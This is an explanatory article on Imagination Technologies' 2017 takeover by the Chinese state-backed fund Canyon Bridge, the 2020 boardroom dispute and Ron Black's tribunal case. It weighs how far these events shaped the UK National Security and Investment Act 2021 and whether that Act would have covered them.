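# Imagination Technologies and the UK National Security and Investment Act 2021

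## The 2017 takeover of Imagination and the 2020 boardroom dispute

Imagination Technologies is a British company that designs graphics processors and licenses the designs to chipmakers. In 2017 Canyon Bridge, a private equity firm whose money came almost entirely from Chinese state-backed investors, bought it for £550 million. In April 2020 those investors tried to put four directors on Imagination's board. The chief executive, Ron Black, resigned in protest, MPs and a minister objected, and the investors dropped the plan. The company's directors dismissed Black within days.

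Britain then had no dedicated law for screening foreign investment. The government introduced the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (the Act) in November 2020 and brought it fully into force in January 2022. It lets ministers review, condition, block or unwind deals on national security grounds. MPs had used the Imagination affair to argue for stronger powers of this kind. The strength of their argument depends on who owned the company and who pressed for the new directors, and common accounts are wrong about both.

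### The business and the loss of Apple

Imagination designs processors but does not make chips. It licenses the designs, known as chip IP, to chipmakers, which build them into their own products and typically pay a licence fee at the start and a royalty on each chip they ship. In a joint letter of April 2020, the chairs of the Foreign Affairs Committee (2020) and three other Commons committees said more than 11 billion chips had shipped with Imagination's designs, and listed Apple, Samsung and the Chinese firm UNISOC among its customers.

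Imagination's main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which draws images on a screen but can also run other heavy computation, including AI. Sir Hossein Yassaie, a former chief executive, told the Foreign Affairs Committee on 5 May 2020 that the chips that let a car detect pedestrians are fully programmable, so the same technology could be used in military targeting (*The FCO's role in blocking foreign asset stripping in the UK*, 2020). Ray Bingham, a Canyon Bridge partner and by then Imagination's acting chief executive, accepted that someone could put the designs to bad use, but thought it would take vast amounts of capital and time. He said the company developed only for consumer products.

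A licence lets the customer use a design, while technology transfer also passes on the knowledge needed to modify and develop it. Speaking about the industry rather than Imagination, Black told the same hearing how a deal can begin as a licence and end as a transfer. The customer takes a licence, then pays separately for help with the source code, then buys training because its engineers lack the expertise. Finally, the customer hires some of the designer's key engineers. Because each step looks ordinary by itself, Black thought that fixed rules would not catch the process and that managers had to judge what the customer intended.

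Imagination supplied the GPUs in Apple's mobile devices for more than a decade, but in 2017 Apple said it would design its own. *Spurned Apple Supplier Imagination Finds a China-Backed Buyer* (Meyer, 2017) reports that the news cut Imagination's share price by 70% and led the company to put itself up for sale. Bingham told MPs that the company eventually lost about half its revenue for a time. A chip IP business is vulnerable to such a loss because its main cost is engineers, whom it must keep paying to develop future products. In 2019 Imagination spent $73 million on research and development, or 84% of its revenue.

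Black, who became chief executive at the start of 2019, won Apple back with a new multi-year licence in 2020. But Ingham (2026), in *Imagination Technologies warns of 'material uncertainty' over future*, reports that revenue fell 39.7% to $65.1 million in 2025, mainly because a long-standing customer, probably Apple, had left. Canyon Bridge tried to sell the business, gave up, and still owns it.

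### The sale to Canyon Bridge

Imagination announced its sale to Canyon Bridge on 22 September 2017. Nine days earlier, President Trump had blocked Canyon Bridge from buying Lattice Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, on national security grounds. Before he did so, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign acquisitions for security risk, had looked at Canyon Bridge's backers. Bingham recalled that CFIUS worried about influence because the backers included a state-owned enterprise.

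Imagination also owned MIPS, an American processor business that could have brought CFIUS into the new deal as well. It sold MIPS separately for $65 million to Tallwood, a US venture capital firm, five years after buying it for $100 million. Meyer noted that this made Washington less likely to try to block the larger sale and left the matter to British regulators. The buyer, which the United States had just turned away, came before ministers in London within one month.

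Accounts of the assurances that followed differ. Bingham told MPs that he had worked with Karen Bradley, then Culture Secretary, and had promised to keep the headquarters and workforce in the UK and to keep the UK as the driving force behind the technology. The four committee chairs had heard that the government told Imagination its new owner was an American firm outside Beijing's control, and that China Reform Holdings, a Chinese state-owned investment company, would remain a passive investor. Both accounts may be true, since they describe different assurances. Canyon Bridge could keep every promise Bingham described and still give China Reform seats on the board. Those promises also seem not to have been legally binding. When the MP Mark Pawsey asked in 2020 for a legal undertaking to stay in the UK, Bingham replied that the owners could consider it.

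Ministers' power over the sale came from the merger provisions of the Enterprise Act 2002. The Competition and Markets Authority examined mergers for their effect on competition, and a Secretary of State could intervene only on a listed public interest ground (national security, media plurality, financial stability or, from June 2020, public health emergencies). The minister issued an intervention notice, the authority investigated and reported, and the minister then decided whether to clear the deal, attach conditions or block it. These provisions covered a deal only if the buyer gained at least material influence, meaning the ability to affect the target's policy without a majority of its shares or votes. The target's UK turnover also had to exceed £70 million, or the merger had to create or enlarge a share of at least 25% in the supply of some product in the UK. In June 2018, after the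 Imagination sale, the government cut the turnover threshold to £1 million for military and dual-use goods, quantum technology and parts of computing hardware, including processor design. Companies did not have to notify anyone of a merger, and a completed deal normally had to be referred for a full investigation within four months.

### The ownership chain

A general partner manages a private equity fund, while limited partners supply the money and formally have no say in running it. At the May 2020 hearing, Tom Tugendhat, who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, asked how much of the fund that owned Imagination came from China Reform. Bingham answered 99%. The company later wrote to correct him and described the chain of ownership.

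| Entity | Holding |
|---|---|
| Canyon Bridge Capital Partners LLC | General partner, with 1% of the fund that owns Imagination |
| Yitai Capital Limited, Hong Kong | Limited partner, with 99% of the fund |
| China Venture Capital Fund Corporation (CVC) | 100% of Yitai |
| China Reform Holdings | 35.29% of CVC, the largest single holding |
| China Pacific Insurance, CCB Capital Management, CCB Trust and Shenzhen Investment Holding | The other 64.71% of CVC |

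China Reform's indirect share of the fund was therefore about 35%, though many accounts still give it as 99%. The correction matters for claims about China Reform alone, but it changes much less about the Chinese state's part in the deal. Either way, Yitai put up 99% of the money, and Imagination's 2017 takeover documents described Yitai as a "Chinese state-owned enterprise".

The main dispute at the hearing was whether the money brought control. Bingham argued that limited partners had no say in governance or in choosing managers and directors, though a general partner naturally listened to them. Tugendhat thought "limited" was a strange word for an investor on that scale. The fund's structure helps his case, because Canyon Bridge had one limited partner and, by Bingham's estimate, Imagination made up 95% of its assets. An ordinary private equity manager has many investors and investments,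 so no single backer can do it much harm.

### April 2020

According to Bingham, China Reform began asking for a place closer to the board in the autumn of 2019, arguing that it could then do more to help the company in China. It later suggested four people, three from China Reform and an Australian citizen from outside the group. The board at the time, according to the trade site Design & Reuse, consisted of Black and the three Canyon Bridge partners (Bingham, Peter Kuo and John Kao). The four nominees would have made up half of an enlarged board of eight.

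On Friday 3 April the chairs of the Foreign Affairs, Defence, Business and Culture committees wrote to the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson. An emergency board meeting to appoint the directors was due on Tuesday 7 April. The chairs asked the government to investigate, obtain a security assessment from the intelligence agency GCHQ, consult the Americans about China Reform, and tell Parliament whether it was considering using its legal powers.

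Black and other senior executives resigned on Monday 6 April. John Rayfield, the chief technical officer, told MPs he resigned because selling designs in the United States would have become very problematic with those directors in place, and he no longer believed the company could succeed.

Oliver Dowden, the Culture Secretary, also intervened. Early in the hearing, Bingham said that, to his knowledge, there had been "no conversations with Government per se" before the owners withdrew the nominations, but he later listed the Secretary of State's office among those whose views had counted, along with management and legal advisers. Tugendhat said the withdrawal came about 24 hours before the meeting, after the plan had become public and the government had objected. Bingham said he did not know whether that was correct. He added that he had since promised to consult Dowden's office about future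 directors.

Bingham offered the withdrawal as proof that Canyon Bridge was independent of China Reform. This is weak evidence, because China Reform withdrew after the executives had resigned and the government had objected. It doesn't show whether the general partner would have refused its largest backer without that pressure. Bingham also said that people had raised concerns internally before the story leaked, but the plan had gone ahead anyway.

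In 2020 China Reform sought representation on the board of Imagination, which it already helped to finance, and perhaps with it a degree of control that a limited partner is not supposed to have. No shares were to change hands, and Canyon Bridge had owned the company outright since November 2017. Press reports and some later law-firm notes nonetheless call the episode an attempted Chinese takeover, as ITPro's *GCHQ and NCSC alerted over Imagination Technologies Chinese takeover* does, or even an attempted takeover by Canyon Bridge.

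### Black's dismissal and the tribunal

The directors agreed orally that Black could withdraw his resignation, told staff that it was "business as usual" and issued a press release. On 7 and 8 April Black asked for written confirmation. On Friday 10 April Bingham telephoned and dismissed him, saying only that this was in the company's best interests. Three days later Bingham, Kao and Kuo (2020) wrote to Tugendhat that the board changes would not take place, and enclosed a factsheet on the company's commitment to the UK.

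Black sued for unfair dismissal, and an employment tribunal in Watford ruled in his favour on liability in a judgment dated 5 December 2024. It held that he was dismissed mainly for making protected disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing or danger that an employer may not legally punish a worker for making. Lennox (2024), in *Tech Biz Unfairly Fired CEO For Whistleblowing On China Deal*, describes these as warnings about the risks of moving the company's headquarters to China in return for investment. Flaherty, in *Imagination CEO to retire, China tribunal reports*, says they also covered concerns about Kuo.

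The Employment Tribunal (2026) returned to the directors' motives in its written reasons on compensation, dated 6 March 2026. It found that Kuo had wanted Black out for some time, at least partly because of the disclosures about him, and that Kao had lost faith in Black over the resignations. Bingham had been willing to keep Black, but went along with the other two to hold the board together "and also due to pressure from China Reform". That finding about Bingham is hard to reconcile with what he told MPs less than four weeks after the dismissal, that limited partners had no say in selecting management. It is the best evidence that China Reform was more than a passive investor, because the panel had heard the case and had no stake in the argument over takeover law.

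The tribunal held Black 20% to blame for his dismissal. It found that a secondary reason for the dismissal was his conduct on 6 April, when he co-ordinated the executives' resignations and brought bad publicity and outside scrutiny on the company. It also concluded that he would have left within six months anyway, so it limited his lost earnings to that period. Black had estimated his total loss at $257 million.

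On 26 January 2026 the Employment Tribunal (2026) awarded him $1,997,257. The largest items were $708,549 for six months' earnings and a year's notice pay, and about $583,000 for lost bonuses. More than half of the bonus sum was for the one-in-three chance that the board would have paid him $1 million for the Apple deal. He also received £27,000 for injury to feelings and £50,500 because the company had dismissed his wife. The tribunal added 25%, the maximum, because the directors had followed no disciplinary procedure. This increase cancelled out the 20% reduction for blame on the earnings and bonuses. The parties agreed the final dollar figure after allowing for tax and the exchange rate.

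### Black's allegations and the owners' account

Black's most serious charge comes from his own testimony, not from a tribunal finding. At the 2020 hearing he declined to answer questions about Imagination, citing his contract, and Bingham said he had no authority to release him from it. Black made the charge on 19 May 2026, in evidence for the Business and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* (2026). He said that China Reform had invited him to a teahouse in Beijing late on a Sunday night, without the Canyon Bridge partners, and asked him to work for it directly, transfer the technology and the British engineers' knowledge to engineers in China, and then lay the British engineers off. He said he refused. He also said that the investors would "just turn off the management fees" when they wanted something from Canyon Bridge, and that he had warned two MPs and GCHQ before resigning,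 without result.

Black says he gave the tribunal the same account of the Beijing meeting, but neither of its 2026 compensation decisions contains a finding about it. The finding that he lost his job for warning about a move to China makes his account more believable, but a tribunal can find that someone made a protected disclosure without deciding that everything in it was true.

The owners describe the takeover as an ordinary investment. Bingham told MPs that his dealings with China Reform had been entirely commercial since late 2016, and that their meetings were almost all about financial results and staffing. He said the investors, like any private equity fund, wanted to sell the company later for more than they had paid, and could make introductions in a fast-growing market. He compared their wish for board seats to that of activist shareholders in America. He also said that no core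 research had moved to China, and attributed the plan to expand there to Black's leadership. The factsheet lists $50 million in interest-free loans from Canyon Bridge since the takeover and a steady UK workforce of about 550.

Those figures support the promises about jobs and headquarters, but they are less useful for explaining why China Reform wanted the seats. Bingham estimated that about 80% of Imagination's revenue came from the West, and his chief technical officer thought the appointments would ruin its American business. The commercial case for the four directors was therefore poor, though an investor interested only in money could still have misjudged that risk, and Bingham said he had no evidence of any other motive.

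The argument over technology transfer outlasted the boardroom dispute. According to Computing's *UK chip designer denies accusations of AI technology transfers to China*, two whistleblowers alleged that Imagination had transferred critical AI technology through its licences to Moore Threads and Biren Technology, Chinese chip firms that the United States sanctioned in 2023. Imagination denied it. UK-China Transparency, a research group whose reporting Black cites for similar claims, asked the Employment Tribunal for documents from his case. The judge refused for a second time in the tribunal's *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited Others 3307544.2020 Reconsideration Judgment* (2026), dated 8 May. The judge ruled that the group wanted the documents in order to investigate the Chinese Communist Party and had not shown that anyone needed them to understand the tribunal's decision.

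## How far the affair shaped the new law

Ministers had been preparing the reform since 2017, and the government introduced the National Security and Investment Bill on 11 November 2020, seven months after the boardroom dispute. Parliament's inquiry gives some support to the view that the Bill was a response to the dispute, but ministers also faced several other pressures that year.

### The case for Imagination's influence

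The inquiry behind the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Striking the balance* (2021) began on 7 April 2020, according to Parliament's entry for the report. Imagination's board was due to appoint the four directors that same day. All four witnesses on 5 May were current or former Imagination executives. The Register's *Ex-Imagination Technologies boss tells UK Foreign Affairs Committee* (2020) reported that the attempted "boardroom coup" had prompted their appearance.

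The witnesses made a good case for changing the law. Sir Hossein Yassaie told the Foreign Affairs Committee that British controls were "lax". He had read part of the Enterprise Act 2002 and found plenty of legal process but nothing that dealt with the complexity of the technology industry. He wanted officials to work out what else a technology could do, assess the risk, and keep some control over how the company was run after a sale. Ron Black suggested scoring takeovers on the likelihood that foreign control would cause trouble and on the possible harm to the economy and to security.

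Ray Bingham may have unintentionally given the best evidence for reform. When the Labour MP Meg Hillier asked him whether the company would have had to tell the government about the four directors, he did not know, and said his legal advice had been that it "probably should". If the owners' advisers could not say whether the company had to tell ministers about a change to half the board, the old regime was unclear on an important point.

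Yassaie's own proposals were modest, however. He thought Britain need not go as far as CFIUS. When Alicia Kearns asked about powers to act after a deal had closed, he suggested that about six months would be reasonable, whereas the Bill gave ministers up to five years.

MPs brought the company up again on 17 November 2020 at the Bill's second reading, the first Commons debate on its principles. In Hansard's *National Security and Investment Bill* (2020), two speakers, both Labour, name Imagination. Stephen Kinnock said that investors tied to the Chinese state had recently attempted a "hostile takeover" of the company, although Canyon Bridge had already owned it for three years. He used the case to argue that apparently private deals can be fronts for authoritarian governments, and that Conservative ministers had been naive about China since 2010. Chi Onwurah, closing the debate for Labour,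 cited the Canyon Bridge takeover and Huawei's role in the 5G network as evidence that the government had been "slow off the mark". Both MPs were complaining that the Bill was late, and neither claimed that Imagination had led to it.

The two ministers who spoke did not mention the company. Nadhim Zahawi, the junior business minister, answered Onwurah's question about Google's purchase of the AI company DeepMind but did not take up Imagination. Tom Tugendhat did not mention it either, which is more surprising because he had led the questioning in May and his inquiry was still open. When he claimed some credit for the Bill, he cited two earlier reports by his committee: *Moscow's Gold* (2018), on corrupt Russian investment, and *A cautious embrace* (2019), in which the committee asked for a power to block stock market listings on security grounds.

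Alok Sharma, the Business Secretary, came closest to acknowledging the affair's influence. He told MPs that hostile actors had got round the old regime by hiding the ultimate owner of an investment, by "funnelling investment through a UK or ally investment fund", or by buying or licensing intellectual property instead of the company. Imagination's buyer, an American-managed fund backed by Chinese state money, fits that description well. Ed Miliband, his Labour shadow, also gave an example close to Imagination's case, in which a foreign-funded firm buys a company that designs graphics processors, routers or microchips. At least one of them probably had Imagination in mind, but both descriptions fit other deals too, so they are weak evidence of what prompted the law.

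### Reform before April 2020

Sharma traced the Bill to a 2017 green paper, which opened the consultation, and a 2018 white paper, which set out firmer proposals. The Labour MP Charlotte Nichols went back to 2016, when Theresa May delayed approval of the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station over the influence of a Chinese state firm. Sir John Hayes, a member of the Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, said that its 2013 report on foreign involvement in critical infrastructure had stimulated the Bill "at least in part". The report found a "stalemate" between security and economic competitiveness. Members of two committees claimed credit for the Bill, so such claims call for some caution.

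While it prepared the new law, the government amended the old regime. Greg Clark, then Business Secretary, cut the turnover threshold in 2018. The cut covered processor design, so chip IP was on the government's list almost two years before the boardroom dispute. In July 2020 the government extended the lower threshold to artificial intelligence, cryptographic authentication and advanced materials.

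James Wild, a Conservative MP who had worked on the 2018 change as a government adviser, described the problem it was meant to solve. In three years at the Ministry of Defence, he had seen a growing number of sales of small firms that made sensitive defence components or new technologies. The firms fell below the threshold, so officials could only have "a quiet word" with the sellers. In more than one case, officials suspected that a hostile state wanted intellectual property for offensive military use. Persuasion stopped all these deals, but Wild thought relying on it was unacceptable. His account is good evidence of why officials wanted reform, but it concerns companies too small for the law to reach, not an investor's hold over a fund manager.

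The legislative programme accompanying the Queen's Speech of December 2019 included a National Security and Investment Bill. China Reform's attempt to appoint directors became public in April 2020, so it cannot explain the decision to legislate.

The 2017 sale is harder to rule out as an influence. The green paper came out in October 2017, between the announcement of the sale and its completion. The sale may have made officials more alert to processor design, but so may the Japanese group SoftBank's 2016 purchase of Arm, a much larger British chip designer. Neither Sharma nor Clark connected the policy to Imagination when they explained its history to the Commons. Clark gave a general reason for updating the law, which was that turnover and price can be poor guides to a technology's importance for security.

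Miliband noted that the Bill went "significantly further" than the white paper, above all by requiring investors to notify deals in 17 sectors and by letting ministers look back five years at deals nobody had notified. The government had consulted on only six months. Any effect of the boardroom dispute on policy should appear in these changes, but ministers gave other reasons for them. Zahawi said that a hostile buyer could easily keep a deal quiet for six months but would find five years much harder. Sharma pointed to similar five-year periods in France and Germany, and to mandatory notification in those countries and the United States. Zahawi's concern about secrecy did not apply to Imagination, whose sale was public from the day the company announced it.

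### Huawei, the pandemic and earlier Chinese deals

The dispute over Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, did more than the Imagination affair to change the mood in Parliament. At least ten MPs raised it at the Bill's second reading. Sir Iain Duncan Smith said the arguments over Huawei at the start of 2020 had exposed how far Britain had fallen behind its allies. That July, the government reversed its policy and banned the company from the 5G network. But the dispute was mainly about buying equipment, which a takeover law does not control, so it explains the demand for action on China better than it explains the Bill's contents.

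The pandemic also raised fears of cheap takeovers. Tugendhat argued that as private investment dried up, companies with access to state money would gain an advantage. He noted that Australia had cut its screening threshold to zero in March 2020, and that France had lowered the shareholding that triggers an inquiry from 25% to 10% in August. Duncan Smith cited Australia's decision to stop a Chinese firm taking a minor stake in AVZ Minerals, a mining company whose value had fallen during the pandemic. Sharma presented the Bill as bringing Britain into line with its allies.

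MPs also named a long list of earlier Chinese investments, few of which resembled Imagination.

| Business | Chinese investor | What the investment involved |
|---|---|---|
| Bio Products Laboratory | Creat Group | Purchase in 2016 of a blood plasma company that had once been part of the NHS |
| British Steel | Jingye Group | Purchase of a steelmaker with works at Scunthorpe, Skinningrove and Teesside |
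| London Taxi Company | Geely | Purchase of a Coventry taxi maker that now builds and exports electric vehicles |
| Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C | China General Nuclear | A third of the first nuclear project and 20% of the second |
| North Sea oil | China National Offshore Oil Corporation | Operations that produced about 25% of British oil |
| Thames Water and Veolia Water | Not named in the debate | Significant shareholdings in both water companies |
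| South Western Railway | MTR, of Hong Kong | A 30% stake in the train operator |

Clark and Duncan Smith drew opposite lessons from these deals. Clark thought British Steel and the taxi maker showed the value of Chinese investment. He said Jingye's purchase of British Steel had protected tens of thousands of jobs, and he did not recall any intellectual property being at risk. Duncan Smith and Tim Loughton, another Conservative, cited a count by the Henry Jackson Society, a think tank, that the Bill would have caught only 23 of 117 Chinese acquisitions over the previous decade. Loughton said that only 23 would have required notification, which was more accurate because ministers could still call in a deal in any sector.

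Forces News raised a case closer to the chip industry, in which Huawei had bought a small British technology company eight years earlier and the sale "hardly made a ripple". The company was probably the Centre for Integrated Photonics, an Ipswich developer of optical components that Huawei bought in 2012. The Imagination case stood out because it combined Chinese state money with processor design, but MPs who wanted a tougher law had plenty of other examples.

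### The argument over scope

The Commons gave the Bill its second reading without a vote. The main disagreement was over what the law should protect besides national security. Sharma said ministers would use the powers only for national security, and that a wider economic test would discourage investment and lead to job losses. Clark agreed, arguing that founders might start their companies elsewhere if they expected the government to stop them selling to a foreign buyer. He thought tighter rules could work in the United States because its start-ups had far more domestic capital.

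Miliband supported the security powers but wanted ministers to be able to protect important industries as well. His main example was the American chipmaker Nvidia's proposed purchase of Arm. He accepted that Nvidia posed none of the risks listed in the government's draft policy statement, which were espionage, disruption and inappropriate leverage, but he feared for Arm because Nvidia competed with companies that Arm supplied. He added that France, Germany, Japan, Australia and the United States recognised a strategic interest in certain industries. Andrew Griffith, a Conservative, replied that Arm had made 22 acquisitions as it grew and might never have succeeded if each had faced such a review.

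Kinnock went further than Miliband and said the Bill drew "a false distinction between national security and economic security". The Imagination case gave this argument little support, because Chinese state control of a graphics processor designer already fell within Sharma's narrow test and could be examined without an industrial strategy test. Yassaie had separated the two issues in May, when Clark asked him why he regretted the sale of Arm. He replied that he wanted to preserve a British network of companies, universities and skilled people, and agreed that this was a matter of industrial strategy. He said the same concern applied to Imagination, apart from any question of security.

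A separate group of MPs wanted to broaden the meaning of national security. Bob Seely, a Conservative, proposed a public interest test that could cover human rights, and the Liberal Democrat Layla Moran also wanted human rights in the Bill. They and Duncan Smith asked for a definition of national security. Others, including the Conservatives Bob Stewart and David Johnston, preferred to leave the term undefined so that ministers could respond to new threats.

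Tugendhat's committee joined this argument late. It was still questioning witnesses on 1 December 2020, according to the transcript of the Foreign Affairs Committee's *The FCDO’s role in blocking foreign asset stripping in the UK* (2020). It published its interim report on 19 January 2021, ten weeks after the Bill was introduced and one day before Report Stage, when the whole House considers amendments.

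The government's reply to the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Striking the balance* (2021) quotes both of the report's recommendations. The committee wanted the law to be as clear as possible about what might count as a national security risk, and wanted the law and its guidance to separate national security from wider public interest or purely economic concerns. Its view on scope was therefore much closer to Sharma's than to Miliband's. Neither recommendation dealt with board appointments, limited partners or chip IP, although the inquiry had begun with all three.

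Zahawi accepted the aims but changed very little. He rejected the amendment Tugendhat had put forward for the committee, saying a fixed definition would stop governments responding quickly to new risks. He thought the Bill already met the second recommendation, because its legal tests referred only to national security and the courts could review a minister's decisions. His one concession was that the next draft of the policy statement, which explains how ministers expect to use the call-in power, would take the committee's comments into account.

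Hansard's *National Security and Investment Bill* (2021) records amendments from other MPs, including one to create a unit to help small companies through screening and another on reports to the Intelligence and Security Committee. The Act contains neither. In the Lords, the government did raise the shareholding that triggers compulsory notification from 15% to 25%, which reduced the burden on investors.

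### Cause, timing and text

The boardroom dispute did not cause the Bill. Ministers had already promised one, and most of their reasons for it were unrelated to the dispute, so Parliament would very probably have received a similar Bill even if China Reform had never nominated any directors.

The dispute may have hastened the Bill, though any effect was probably small. The government had promised the legislation in a Queen's Speech without committing to a date, and the pandemic gave ministers an excuse for delay. From April 2020 they also faced an open inquiry into the case, which was awkward because they had let the 2017 sale through. But concerns about Huawei and cheap takeovers were also pressing them to legislate in those months, and nobody at second reading said that Imagination had brought the Bill forward.

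The claim that the affair altered the text is the weakest. The provisions that went beyond the white paper followed foreign models, and the committee's inquiry led to a promise about guidance but no amendment. The affair clearly did lead to the inquiry itself. *Sovereignty not for sale*, by the law firm Linklaters, names the events at Imagination as the origin of the committee's final report, which appeared in July 2021, more than two months after the Bill became law.

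## Whether the Act would have stopped what happened at Imagination

If the Act had been in force in 2017, Canyon Bridge would have needed approval to buy Imagination. It is much less clear whether ministers could have reviewed the four board nominations of 2020. The Act covers only part of the technology transfer that Ron Black described to MPs. Ministers cannot use it against the purchase or the nominations now, because it applies only to events from 12 November 2020 onward.

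### How the Act works

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2021) applies to trigger events, in which a person gains control of an organisation or an asset. A foreign company can be a target if it operates in the UK or supplies customers there. A person gains control of a company by acquiring some right or interest in it, or in relation to it, with one of these results:

- Their shareholding rises above 25%, above 50%, or to 75% or more.
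- Their share of the votes passes one of the same thresholds.
- They have enough votes to pass or block any class of shareholder resolution.
- They gain material influence over the company's policy, having had none before.

If the company works in one of 17 listed sectors, a buyer whose deal would produce any of the first three results must notify the government and wait for approval. Gaining material influence does not require notification in any sector. Once officials accept the notice, ministers have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for assessment. The assessment lasts up to 30 working days, which ministers can extend by 45, and then further if the buyer agrees. Time spent waiting for information that ministers have demanded does not count. Ministers can also make an interim order to stop the parties from going ahead during the assessment.

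The assessment ends with clearance or a final order. To make an order, the minister must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that there is a trigger event and that it creates a risk to national security. The terms must be necessary and proportionate. They can require or forbid particular actions and appoint someone to supervise them, so an order can range from a minor condition to a forced sale.

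If a buyer completes a notifiable deal without approval, the deal is legally void, although ministers can validate it later. The buyer also risks up to five years in prison, or a civil penalty of up to £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Breaching a final order carries the same maximum penalties, and ministers can add a daily fine.

For other deals, notification is voluntary, but ministers can call in a deal that nobody notified. They must do so within six months of learning about it and within five years of the deal taking place. The five-year limit does not apply if the buyer was required to notify and didn't. If false or misleading information materially affected a decision, ministers can reopen it by issuing a new call-in within six months of discovering the falsehood.

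### Where chip companies fall in the list

Since the Act came into force, chips have fallen under two of its 17 sectors, advanced materials (which includes semiconductors) and computing hardware. HCR Law's *National Security Investment Act flowchart* (2024) lists both. Imagination almost certainly belongs under computing hardware, since the government used that category for processor design when it amended the old regime in 2018.

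In July 2025 the government proposed merging the two into a single semiconductors sector and adding advanced packaging (the methods of joining chips together) and more of the process of designing processors and memory chips. It published its decisions in March 2026 in the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). Some of the 23 responses on semiconductors asked ministers to leave out mature technology. Ministers kept the wide scope because chips have both civilian and military uses and many other critical technologies depend on them. With new sectors for water and critical minerals, the list will grow from 17 to 19 sectors, according to McGrath and Freedman (2026), in *Merger Control 2026*.

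These changes need new regulations, which the government had not made when the defence think tank RUSI published *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict* on 28 September 2026. None appear to have followed by early December, so the original definitions still apply. The delay matters little for Imagination, which is covered under both the original and the changed definitions.

### The 2017 purchase

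Canyon Bridge went from owning none of Imagination to owning all of it. Under the Act it would have had to notify the government and could not lawfully have completed the purchase without approval.

Under the old regime, ministers probably had no power to intervene, because Imagination's UK turnover seems to have been below the £70 million threshold. Its research spending in 2019 implies worldwide revenue of about $87 million, or £68 million. Losing Apple had cut its revenue by about half for a time, so its 2017 revenue was probably around £135 million. The test counted only UK sales, and Apple accounted for roughly half the total, so UK sales would have been close to the threshold only if nearly every other customer had been British. Two of the best known, Samsung and UNISOC, were Korean and Chinese.

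The alternative share-of-supply test normally required the buyer to be in the same business already, and Canyon Bridge was not. Ray Bingham told the Foreign Affairs Committee that the firm's only other investment was a stake of much less than 10% in a start-up. The competition authority had wide discretion over how it defined a market, so a determined minister might have found an argument, though a weak one.

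In May 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, asked how the 2017 deal had got through Britain's screening regime after CFIUS had blocked the same buyer. The deal probably never entered the regime. Black said the Canyon Bridge partners had told him that the British government had "vetted" them, but ministers issued no intervention notice, and the assurances ministers obtained may have been all they could get. If the sale had come a year later, the new £1 million threshold would probably have given them jurisdiction.

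Under the Act, ministers would have had a strong reason to call the deal in, because the United States had just blocked Canyon Bridge's bid for Lattice. It is less clear whether they would have prohibited it. They accepted promises about jobs and headquarters in 2017, which suggests they might have preferred conditions to a ban.

Even approval with conditions could have prevented the dispute of 2020. A final order could have barred the fund's investors from choosing directors, or required the government's consent to changes on the board, and breaking it would have been a crime. If Canyon Bridge's notice had described China Reform as a passive investor and this had proved false, ministers could have reopened their approval. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gave them false information would have faced up to two years in prison. All of this depends on somebody checking. Black told the Business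 and Trade Committee that the new rules were "quite good", but that in his experience at Imagination follow-up was "pretty much non-existent".

### The 2020 board nominations

The plan to appoint four directors involved no sale of shares. The Act's voting tests cover shareholders' votes at general meetings but not directors' votes on a board. Notification would therefore probably not have been compulsory, and the government would have had to rely on the Act's material influence test.

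The seats would arguably have given China Reform such influence. Four directors out of eight could have deadlocked the board, and the investors behind them had supplied almost all the fund's money. But only three of the four came from China Reform, and three votes out of eight could not have blocked a decision. The Act also requires the investor to acquire a right or interest. An agreement letting China Reform fill the seats would probably qualify. But if Canyon Bridge had appointed people China Reform suggested, and kept the power to remove them, China Reform probably would not have acquired a right.

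Someone whose existing interest or right already gives them material influence also cannot trigger the Act by gaining more of it, unless they pass one of the share or vote thresholds. Tom Tugendhat thought that the investors' 99% stake in the fund gave them such influence. Black made a similar argument in 2026, estimating that a fund of this kind would pay its three partners about $20 million a year in fees, which gave their one investor obvious influence over them. If they were right, the investors may have had material influence since 2017, and the nominations would not have been a new trigger event. Stronger evidence of earlier control would therefore have weakened the case for review. The government could have replied that the earlier influence did not rest on any legal right.

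The old regime was wider on this point, because a move from material influence to actual control of a company's policy could count as a new merger. The turnover threshold for processor designers had also fallen to £1 million by April 2020. Ministers may therefore have had a usable power at that time, perhaps a better one than the Act would have given them.

Notification could still have been compulsory under Schedule 1 to the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, which sets out when one person counts as holding another's shares. An investor counts as holding the shares a fund holds if it has a majority stake in the fund, which includes actually exercising "dominant influence or control" over it. Two parties that share a "common purpose", for instance by co-ordinating their influence over a company's governance, each count as holding their combined shares. If China Reform had first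 reached either position in 2020, the law could have treated it as newly acquiring all of Canyon Bridge's shares in Imagination, and it would have had to notify.

This argument is weak. China Reform owned only about 35% of the company at the top of the ownership chain, so the government would have had to show that China Reform dominated that company or was acting together with others, and that the relationship changed in 2020. Notifying the government, as Bingham's lawyers had advised, would still be sensible under the Act, but would most likely be voluntary.

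The Act's main advantage would have been speed. Ministers need only a reasonable suspicion to call in a plan still under discussion, and they could then have made an interim order to postpone the board meeting of 7 April. They would have needed firmer grounds for a final order. In fact, China Reform gave way to informal pressure within days.

### Technology transfer

The Act's asset rules unevenly cover the four steps by which, in Black's account, a licence can turn into a technology transfer.

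Assets under the Act include trade secrets, source code, algorithms, designs and software, if someone uses them in connection with activities in the UK or with supplies to people there. Imagination's designs qualify because its British engineers work on them. A person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right or interest that lets them use it, use it more than before, or direct how others use it.

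| Step in Black's account | Is it a trigger event under the Act? |
|---|---|
| The customer takes a licence | Probably, because it gains a right to use the design |
| The customer pays for help with the source code | Probably, if it gains a right to use or alter the code |
| The customer buys training | Uncertain: techniques can be assets, but the customer must gain a right in relation to them |
| The customer hires the designer's engineers | Probably not, because a job contract gives the new employer no right to the old employer's designs |

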